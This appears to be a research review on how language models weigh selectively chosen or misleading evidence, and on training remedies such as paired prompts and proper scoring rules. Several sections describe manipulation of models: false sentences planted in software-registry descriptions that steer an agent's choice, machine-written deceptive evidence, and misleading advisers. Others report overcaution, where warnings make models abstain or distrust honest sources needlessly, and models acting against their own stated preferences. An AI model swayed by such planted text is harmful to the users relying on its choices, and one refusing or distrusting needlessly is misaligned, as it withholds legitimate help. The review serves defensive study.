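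Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model could correctly identify the better sources when asked separately. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did not apply such a judgement in one summary. Its reasoning identified a story as creative writing that needed corroboration and found none, yet it still included the story's invented grant programme in the summary.

In the first task, any answer other than an abstention counted as a failure, even a reply that gave the figure and added that it came from a story. Such a reply would have served the user fairly well. All these models are also old.

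Source labels can affect a model's answer even when nobody asks it to judge the sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation. When the tables had named sources, most models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse this preference.

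Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They made 195 comparisons, each of one model on one pair of source types or features. In 139, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour but stronger. In 38, the model clearly stated one preference and clearly acted on the opposite one. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still usually picked one of the two tables, though nothing in the prompt showed which was right.

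### Telling models about motives

Checking the quality of documents doesn't show why they were chosen. A drug company could supply five excellent trials that it chose because they were positive, and a model that checks only quality would accept them.

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models allow for what a speaker stands to gain. In one experiment, models rated options in finance, real estate and medicine after someone recommended them. The experiment varied how close the recommender was to the listener and how much they earned from the recommendation, and models were given both facts. Models that answered without extended reasoning adjusted their ratings much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9. Reasoning models matched people less well, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.87.

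Wu and colleagues then used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos. The correlation between the models' ratings and those of an ideal reasoner fell below 0.2, compared with at least 0.78 for the non-reasoning models in the simple version. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlation substantially. So models can take a speaker's motive into account when the text states it plainly and contains little else, but they often fail to do so when the text also includes product details and a sales pitch.

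A high correlation shows that models discount the right speakers more, but not that they discount them enough. A model that made only a tenth of the right adjustment for every speaker would still have a perfect correlation. In the running example, such a model could lower its estimate from 98% to 97% after learning the sponsor's rule, when the right estimate is 40%.

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a second model infer the motive. They used GPT-4.1 to write false claims based on real news stories, then to write and repeatedly revise evidence for them until it was hard to refute. Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, some of which misled by leaving out context, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with it.

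Wan and colleagues then put a short note by an "analyst" model before each piece of evidence, describing the deceptive intent behind it. Notes by GPT-4.1 lowered GPT-5's rating to 2.81, reversing 56% of the rise. Notes by GPT-5 itself lowered it only to 3.37, reversing 27%. Across the four models tested with notes, the average reductions in rating ranged from 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on which model read the evidence and which wrote the notes.

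All the claims were false, so an analyst that cast suspicion on everything would have scored as well as one that could recognise deception. Wan and colleagues did check that intent was recognisable, but their check showed that GPT-5 recognised the evidence as supporting the claim in about 99% of cases, and honest evidence for a true claim supports it too. To show that such notes help with selected papers, an experiment would have to include fair sets of papers and check that the notes do not change the answers for those sets.

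### Labelling a claim or removing it

Shopping and software agents often read descriptions written by people who want their product chosen. In *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), an agent had to choose one of two software packages from a registry. One publisher's description included a false sentence about the rival package, for example that work on it had stopped. The registry's own data favoured the rival, which had more recent updates and many more downloads.

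Without protection, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose the package with the false sentence in all 72 cases. Louck and colleagues then tried several ways of telling the model about the source and of removing text. They also measured how often each method changed the model's choice between ordinary packages.

| Change to the descriptions | False claims that still worked | Ordinary choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
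| Present the text as the publisher's own statement | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| The same, with a warning that nobody has verified it | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Label the suspect sentence and forbid its use | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Remove the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Remove all descriptions | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

Naming the speaker had no effect. The model often repeated that the publisher had said the rival was retired, but still treated the rival as retired in its reasoning. Louck and colleagues draw on the logic of computer access control, which distinguishes knowing that someone stated something from having a reason to believe it. Selection calls for the same care, because five positive trials shown by a sponsor are much weaker evidence than five randomly drawn trials that all turned out positive.

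The targeted label was nearly as effective as removal, but it combined information with an instruction not to let the sentence decide the choice. It still sometimes backfired because the model mistook the label for an official warning about the honest package.

These results may not hold for other models. The false sentence worked on every decision by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but on only about half of decisions across thirteen other models, with rates ranging from none to almost all. Removing false text also may not help with selected papers. A program could find and delete the one false sentence in the registry entry, but the five papers may contain no false sentences. Deleting the papers themselves would discard real evidence, which even hand-picked papers contain.

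### Lack of understanding or failure to apply it

A model that ignores a warning may not understand what the warning implies, or may understand and not apply it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating these two explanations. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, worked on 24 tasks in which they had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choose the best deal from listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, offered suggestions meant either to help or to mislead them.

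Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. Misleading advice lowered this by 41 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 20. Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the suggested actions from −1 (completely against the goal) to +1 (ideal). The average rating was −0.47 for misleading advice and +0.54 for helpful advice. They conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser too readily.

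This is good evidence that the models failed to apply what they understood, though we can't tell from averages alone how often a model followed a suggestion it had rated as harmful. Asking for a rating may also have made the models more careful than usual.

The remedies support the same conclusion, since the same models did much better when the step that evaluated the advice did not include the persuasive text. Under misleading advice, a reminder that the advice could be helpful or manipulative recovered 18 points, while a structured procedure recovered 36. The procedure used three separate conversations: one identified the action the adviser was arguing for, another rated that action without the adviser's argument, and the third chose an action without any advice. A formula then combined the results and gave the adviser less weight after each bad suggestion. On the coding tasks, the reminder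 gained less than one point and the procedure gained 22.5.

Suspicion did harm when the adviser was helpful. The reminder lowered success by 15.6 points and the procedure by 17.2. By these figures, the reminder raises overall success only if more than about 46% of advisers are trying to mislead, and the procedure only if more than about 32% are. Few people who attach papers to a question want to mislead, so a standing instruction to distrust them would probably do more harm than good.

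Zhang, Jiang and Lu's experiment on track records also suggests that models fail to apply what they know, since GPT-5.4 always identified the more reliable source but hardly used that information. But recognizing an unreliable source or bad advice is easier than judging how much weight selected evidence deserves. Every paper in the running example is reliable, so the model has to work out what the sponsor could have shown if the treatment did not work. None of these experiments tested whether models can do that.

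Enke's study of people included the right kind of comparison, because he also asked directly for the average of the hidden numbers, and most people could give it. A researcher could do the same with a model by adding requests to the direct test proposed in the previous section. Each request would state the running example's rates and starting probability, and would need a separate conversation because one question could provide a hint for the next.

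| Request to the model | Correct answer | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|
| If the treatment does not work, how likely is it that at least five of twenty trials are positive? | 37% | The model can't work out what the sponsor would have to show |
| The sponsor's five positive papers were 2.7 times as likely to arrive if the treatment works. How likely is it to work? | 40% | The model can't combine evidence with its starting probability |
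| Here are the five papers and the sponsor's rule. How likely is the treatment to work? | 40% | Depends on the other answers |
| The same, with a reminder to consider what the sponsor would have sent if the treatment did not work | 40% | Depends on the other answers |

A model that gets the first two right and the third wrong has the necessary skills but isn't using them. If it answers correctly after the reminder, its reasoning probably left out selection before, which is what Enke concluded about many of his participants. If the reminder makes no difference, the model may be failing to connect the first calculation to the papers, or the papers' conclusions may be influencing its answer more than that calculation does.

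The remedy depends on which of these is true. A reminder is easy to add and suits a model that overlooks how the documents were chosen. If the content of the papers is the problem, the model could estimate in a separate conversation how the user probably chose them, without reading their findings, and a program could combine that estimate with the results. Neither remedy would help a model that fails the first question, because it could not apply the selection rule.

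## Whether training can teach models to allow for selection

Training changes a model's behaviour without the developer having to repeat a reminder in every conversation. It already affects how far a model defers to the documents it is given, often as a side effect. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to defer more, or to defer only when a document warrants it. Most of this work concerns false or unhelpful documents rather than selectively chosen ones, but it shows which examples and rewards change a model's behaviour, and with what drawbacks.

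### How instruction tuning shifts the balance

Instruction tuning helps turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant by training it to reproduce good answers to example requests. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's reliance on its context increases only early in this tuning, even though many of the requests come with a document.

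Researchers tuned three open models of about seven billion parameters and tested them during training with documents that contradicted what the models had already learned. On a test with invented passages about world events, the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that followed the passage rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. Its average score on standard benchmarks kept rising after the decline began. Telling the model to prioritize the context did not prevent the decline.

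Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the rise and fall in reliance on documents. Reliance on documents about capitals still rose and fell when they removed the 5% of tuning examples that mentioned countries or capitals, so the cause wasn't that the model had memorised facts during tuning that contradicted the test documents. The same thing happened when they kept only examples that had a document, so the cause wasn't a shortage of those examples either.

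The cause seems to be training examples that the model can answer without the document. If a user asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and attaches an overview of his career, the model can answer from memory, but it has to read an attached table of scores to rank the players in it. When Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the document, the model's reliance on context barely fell during training.

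Their explanation is that training changes a model most where its errors are largest. At first, the largest errors are on examples that require the document, so the model learns to use it. As those errors shrink, examples with redundant documents have more influence on training, and the model can reduce its remaining errors on them by relying on memory. They prove this only for a single-layer network, under simplifying assumptions.

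Selection neglect may have a similar origin. If the reference answers in tuning data follow from the attached documents, a model can learn to produce them without considering how the documents were chosen. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) report that even examples that depend on a document at all are rare in three common collections. Marking those examples during training improved the models' results on tasks that depend on a document.

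Instruction tuning makes models harder to mislead with a bare assertion. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The researchers stated a false claim either in one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a fluent passage with supporting details. The table shows how often each model followed the false claim.

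| Model | One sentence: base | One sentence: tuned | Passage: base | Passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Research papers are much more like the passage than the single sentence, so this resistance would probably do little against five favourable papers.

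Pandere and colleagues also found that mostly the same attention heads resolved the conflict between memory and context before and after tuning, but with different strengths. Suppressing the five most important context heads in the base Gemma model cut its rate of following the false sentence by 83 percentage points. Tuning therefore seems to have adjusted an existing balance between memory and context. A general adjustment would not be enough to allow for selection, because a model has to give the same papers more or less weight depending on how they were selected.

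### Training models to follow their documents

Some researchers regard a model's reliance on memory as the problem. They train it on documents that contradict what it knows, and treat the document's answer as correct. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares several such methods and adds one called ProbeRAG. This method splits the documents into single statements and discards those unrelated to the question. A small classifier then reads the model's internal state to identify statements that conflict with its prior knowledge, and training pushes the model to pay more attention to them:

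loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × attention loss

The attention loss falls as the model attends more to the conflicting statements, and λ sets the weight of this loss. On questions whose documents contained several false facts, Llama 3.1 8B originally gave the document's exact answer 22.5% of the time. An earlier method, Context-DPO, raised this to 67.7%, and ProbeRAG raised it to 87.7%. Context-DPO made no difference to Qwen3-8B, which stayed at about 50%.

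These scores count a false answer as a success, so they also measure how easily a false document could mislead the trained model. ProbeRAG would be especially unhelpful with selected papers. If the model remembered trials that found no benefit, its training would make it attend more to the five papers because they conflicted with that memory.

The benefits of training on false documents are also narrow. Goyal and colleagues found that adding question-and-answer examples with altered facts made models rely more on context for similar questions, but not in other kinds of conflict, such as an instruction to end a famous quotation with the wrong word. They also found that updating only the parts of the model that direct its attention increased reliance on context in some tasks but could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

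### When training weakens memory

Training with accurate, relevant documents can also have drawbacks. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents. Zero, four or eight of them were from the question's field and the rest were from other fields, so the amount of relevant information varied while the number of documents stayed the same.

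Models trained with more relevant documents did better on new questions when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when they had no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that a model stores less information during training when it can find that information in the context.

Their mathematical argument considers the least task information, I, that a model must store to keep its error at or below a level ρ when it can see a context of length k. For a longer context of length m, they prove:

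I(m, ρ) ≤ I(k, ρ)

The proof works because a model with the longer context can ignore the extra text and behave like one with the shorter context. It shows that a longer context allows a model to store less, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a model. In one set of artificial tasks, models depended more on the context as the number of worked examples increased for simple operations on bits and strings, but their dependence stayed the same for an arithmetic task.

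Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on the same amount of text from long books, varying only how much text the models processed at once. Scores on language-understanding and multiple-choice tests peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then fell. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, likewise reports that training with documents makes models attend more to supplied information and use prior knowledge less.

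That trade is a poor one for selected evidence, because a model that stores less is less likely to remember the missing trials.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models that memorize fewer facts. Before training, a program replaces names in the text with labels such as PERSON184, so the model learns how language works but has little chance to link facts to particular people or places. During use, the program also replaces the names in each question and document, then restores them in the answer.

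Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in this step. The models without names could recall almost no facts, but they used retrieved documents better. At 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the model without names scored 44.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, while the ordinary model scored 35.7%. It declined to answer 19% of these questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model. In a separate comparison limited to cases where the search had missed the right passage, it scored 62.7 against 54.3. Its stated confidence also matched its accuracy better.

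These models were small, and Cohen and colleagues tuned both versions on each benchmark, so the advantage may differ in a large assistant. Abstaining more often would help when a document obviously lacks the answer, but the five papers appear to contain an answer, and the model would have no memory of other trials to check it against. Replacing names could also hide which company sponsored a paper.

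### Teaching a model when to trust a document

Larger models may not learn on their own when to reject what they are shown. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several worked examples that all followed a false rule, such as a pseudoscientific claim about physics, and then asked a new question. The prompt's wording implied that the rule was only a personal theory or an unsupported revision, but did not call it false. They measured the share of correct answers among replies that matched either the correct answer or the false rule's answer.

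The resistance rate fell from 27.6% for the smallest Qwen3 base model to 24.1% for one with 14 billion parameters, while the ability to learn from valid examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. The fall is small, but the larger model's greater ability clearly did not make it more resistant. Among recent commercial and open models, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 55.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 13.6%.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called J-ICL, which trains models on paired prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one has examples of a valid rule and the other has examples of a false rule described as private or not in use. The model learns only from the correct final answer, without a label for whether the rule applies. Across four models, J-ICL improved learning from valid examples by an average of 5.8 points and accuracy on the misleading prompts by 9.2 points. Earlier methods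 that trained models only to follow examples had lowered that accuracy by up to 15 points.

J-ICL's matched prompts have the same correct answer, so a model that already knows the answer could do well by ignoring the examples. Li and colleagues limit this problem by including other prompts that teach the model to follow valid examples. For selected papers, the correct answer has to change between the two prompts, so that no fixed answer could be right for both.

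Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, train models to compare a document with their own knowledge. They call the aim "situated faithfulness" and measure it as:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with correct documents + accuracy with false documents) ÷ 2

The researchers train the model with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. The model writes both replies. When its own answer is wrong, they give it a correct document and ask it to explain why the document is right. They then tell it, falsely, that the document is wrong and ask it to defend its own answer. The first explanation is the preferred reply. When the model's own answer is right and the document is false, the preferred reply is the one that defends the model's answer.

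The table gives averages for Llama 3 8B over six sets of questions.

| Version | Correct document | False document | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0% |
| Asked to weigh the document against its own knowledge | 79.5% | 27.5% | 53.5% |
| The same, after training | 82.5% | 42.3% | 62.4% |

The trained model scored an average of 32 points higher than the standard prompt with false documents and 9 points lower with correct ones. By these averages, it gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 23% of documents are false. The loss seems to come from weighing the evidence rather than from the training, since the trained model did better with both kinds of document than the untrained model did when weighing the evidence.

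Training the model to choose an answer without writing out its reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on average. GPT-4o's explanations also worked less well than the model's own, probably because GPT-4o's relied on facts that the smaller model did not know.

Huang and colleagues reward the model for deciding whether the document or its own memory is correct. The five papers are all accurate, so this reward would not teach the model to discount them unless it had already learned that the treatment did not work.

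Training on paired contexts can teach a model to respond to a change in the evidence. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* used its pairs of sufficient and insufficient documents to test 39 models, most of which answered too readily. Gemma 4 31B, for example, answered 23.0% of questions whose documents lacked the key information and declined 7.5% of those whose documents contained it. Reasoning at length raised the share of questions Qwen3.6-27B answered without the key information from 27.9% to 56.6%. Some answers given without that information were correct facts from memory, but the test still counted them as errors.

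The paper also reports training models on different mixtures of examples. Models that saw more examples calling for an answer answered more often without evidence, and those that saw more examples calling for abstention declined too often. When the two kinds of example came from different datasets, models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking the evidence. A developer who took training examples of selected papers from advertisements and examples of representative papers from medical journals would risk the same problem.

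### What reinforcement learning can add

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that earned more reward. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how this affects a model that already weighs evidence well. They trained small models from scratch on nine million text games in which they knew the correct probability at every step.

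In one game, a key normally opens a chest four times out of five. In a small share of games, v, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is:

P(changed) = v ÷ (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

If locks change 5% of the time, the probability that the lock has changed is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes about 44%. The training games came from a simulated player who switched with these probabilities, and the base models learned to copy it closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

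Reinforcement learning with a reward for finishing the game changed these figures to 10% and 77%. The models made better choices, but their probabilities no longer matched the evidence. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that the reward depended on good choices, not accurate beliefs. A model rewarded for correctly answering "works" or "does not work" could likewise learn to sound more certain about the five papers than the evidence supports.

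Reinforcement learning also failed when the base model rarely tried the right action. The method compared groups of attempts at the same problem, and the model could learn to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. When early switching occurred in at most one in 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and the model became even less likely to choose the hammer. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level succeeded. A run had about an even chance of success when the researchers expected 35 groups to contain a winning switch.

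If a model almost never questions how papers were selected, a reward for doing so may have nothing to reinforce. Encouragingly, runs that succeeded usually learned to switch for all nine rules in the test, including one for which the hammer had never been tried during reinforcement learning. These were tiny models in simple games, so large assistants may not generalise in the same way.

### A reward for accurate probabilities

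A developer could combine matched prompts with a reward for accurate probabilities, though none of the training studies described here tested this combination. Both prompts in a pair would include the same five positive papers, either drawn at random from twenty trials or chosen by the sponsor, as in two conditions of the direct test described earlier. The correct probabilities are again 98% and 40%, respectively.

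The reward should come from a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a model that reports the correct probability. The Brier score is one example, with a loss of (q − Y)² for a reported probability q and an outcome Y of 1 or 0. If the correct probability is p, the expected loss is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model cannot change the first term on the right, which reflects real uncertainty, but it can reduce the second to zero by reporting q = p. With the sponsor's papers, p is 0.40, so reporting 98% gives an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.58², or about 0.58, while reporting 40% gives an expected loss of 0.24.

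Training with a different scoring rule can teach a model the wrong answer. The table compares the Brier loss with the absolute error, |q − Y|, and the logarithmic loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true outcome.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute error | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 2.36 |
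| 40% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | Infinite |

Absolute error would train the model to report 0%, even though it looks like a reasonable loss. The logarithmic loss is proper and penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier loss, but a single wrong report of 0% or 100% could dominate training.

The rewards must come from outside the model. Its own confidence would be a poor basis for them, since *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* reports that misleading documents often make models confidently wrong. Simulated literatures like those in the direct test can supply the outcomes. A program would pair cases that contain the same five positive papers but used different rules to select them.

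The two cases in a pair must come from separate simulated literatures. Suppose a developer applied both rules to the same twenty trials to save time, and kept the pair only if both rules delivered five positive papers. Whenever a random draw contains five positive papers, the sponsor can also find five, so the random draw alone would determine which pairs were kept. The treatment would then work in 98% of the sponsor's cases as well, and the model would learn from training that selection makes no difference.

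With correct pairs in equal numbers, a model that ignored the selection rule would do best by always reporting about 69%, halfway between the two answers, for an average Brier loss of 0.21. Using the rule correctly would lower the loss to 0.13, so the reward favors using the rule.

A graded reward also makes rare behaviour easier to reinforce, because it can reward a partial correction. With the sponsor's papers, a report of 90% has a lower expected loss than one of 98%. Individual outcomes are noisy, however. The treatment works in 40% of these cases, and in those the report of 98% has the lower loss. Since the simulation reveals the correct probability, the developer could avoid this noise, without changing the best answer, by using the squared difference between the reported and correct probabilities, (q − p)², as the loss.

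If every attempt reports 98%, the model still learns nothing from comparing them. The developer could first tune the model on worked explanations of how a sponsor's choice affects the evidence. Huang and colleagues' results suggest having the model write these explanations itself, given the correct probability as a hint.

Igoe and colleagues provide some precedent, having reduced a small model's overreaction to evidence by rewarding accurate probabilities. But they did not vary how the evidence was selected, so whether a model would learn to take selection into account remains open.

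### Warnings, distrust and cue words

The Brier loss trains the probability a model reports, but it does not train the model to warn the user about selection. A model could learn to report 40% when asked for a probability and still write that the treatment works. A developer would therefore also have to reward what the model writes, but if every warning were rewarded, the model would add one to every answer.

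Even an instruction to be careful can make models too cautious. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models true statements about the wrong year, place or person. On questions the models could answer without documents, these statements led them to a particular wrong answer 29.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable documents and otherwise abstain roughly halved these errors, but mainly because the models declined to answer much more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy when the right document was present.

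Training could instead make the value of a warning depend on how much selection matters:

value of a warning = (answer for a random sample − correct answer)² − c

The squared term is the extra Brier loss of a reader who mistakes the papers for a random sample. The fixed penalty, c, represents the time and attention a warning takes from the reader. For the sponsor's five papers, the squared term is about 0.34, so a warning is worthwhile unless c is larger than that. When the user has supplied every trial, the term is zero and a warning only takes up the reader's time and attention. If the selection process is unknown but 1% of users follow the sponsor's rule, the correct answer is 84% and the term is about 0.02. A warning is then worthwhile only if the developer sets c below that figure.

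Needless distrust is harder to avoid because nobody knows how often real users select papers by their results. Many training prompts should say nothing about selection, since few users describe it. Suppose a developer balances the dataset by having half the users in these prompts follow the sponsor's rule. The model would learn to report a probability of about 42%. If only 1% of real users followed the rule, needless distrust would add about 0.18 to the model's expected Brier loss.

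Balanced pairs are still useful for prompts that state the selection rule, because the rule gives the model a reason to treat the papers differently. In prompts that don't state the rule, the developer could state what share of users are selective and vary that share from 0% to 50%. This would reward the model for using the stated share instead of learning one fixed level of suspicion. In real use, no one states the share, so the model would still need its own realistic estimate.

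The simplest shortcut for a model would be to learn cue words. If every sponsor in the training data picked positive papers from twenty trials, the model could answer 40% whenever "sponsor" appeared, without accounting for how the papers were selected. Varying the number of trials would prevent this, because the correct answer depends on that number even when the selection rule stays the same. The training data should also include sponsors who supply every trial they ran, and neutral people, such as librarians, who unknowingly use a search that favours positive results.

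The hardest training examples would separate the sponsor's motive from how the trials were selected. If a sponsor draws five trials at random, once, and sends them only because all five are positive, the probability that the treatment works is still 98%. A model that reacts to the sponsor's motive will give too low a figure. It should get the figure right if it has learned to consider what would have arrived if the treatment did not work.

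To check for this, a developer should reserve whole kinds of selection for testing. For example, training might include only people who choose papers by their results, and the test might include users who search for "benefits of" a treatment. Rewording a sponsor's selection rule that the model saw in training would make the test too easy. The final test should use real papers and ordinary requests, since a model could solve simulated problems with stated probabilities and still take a real set of favourable papers at face value.
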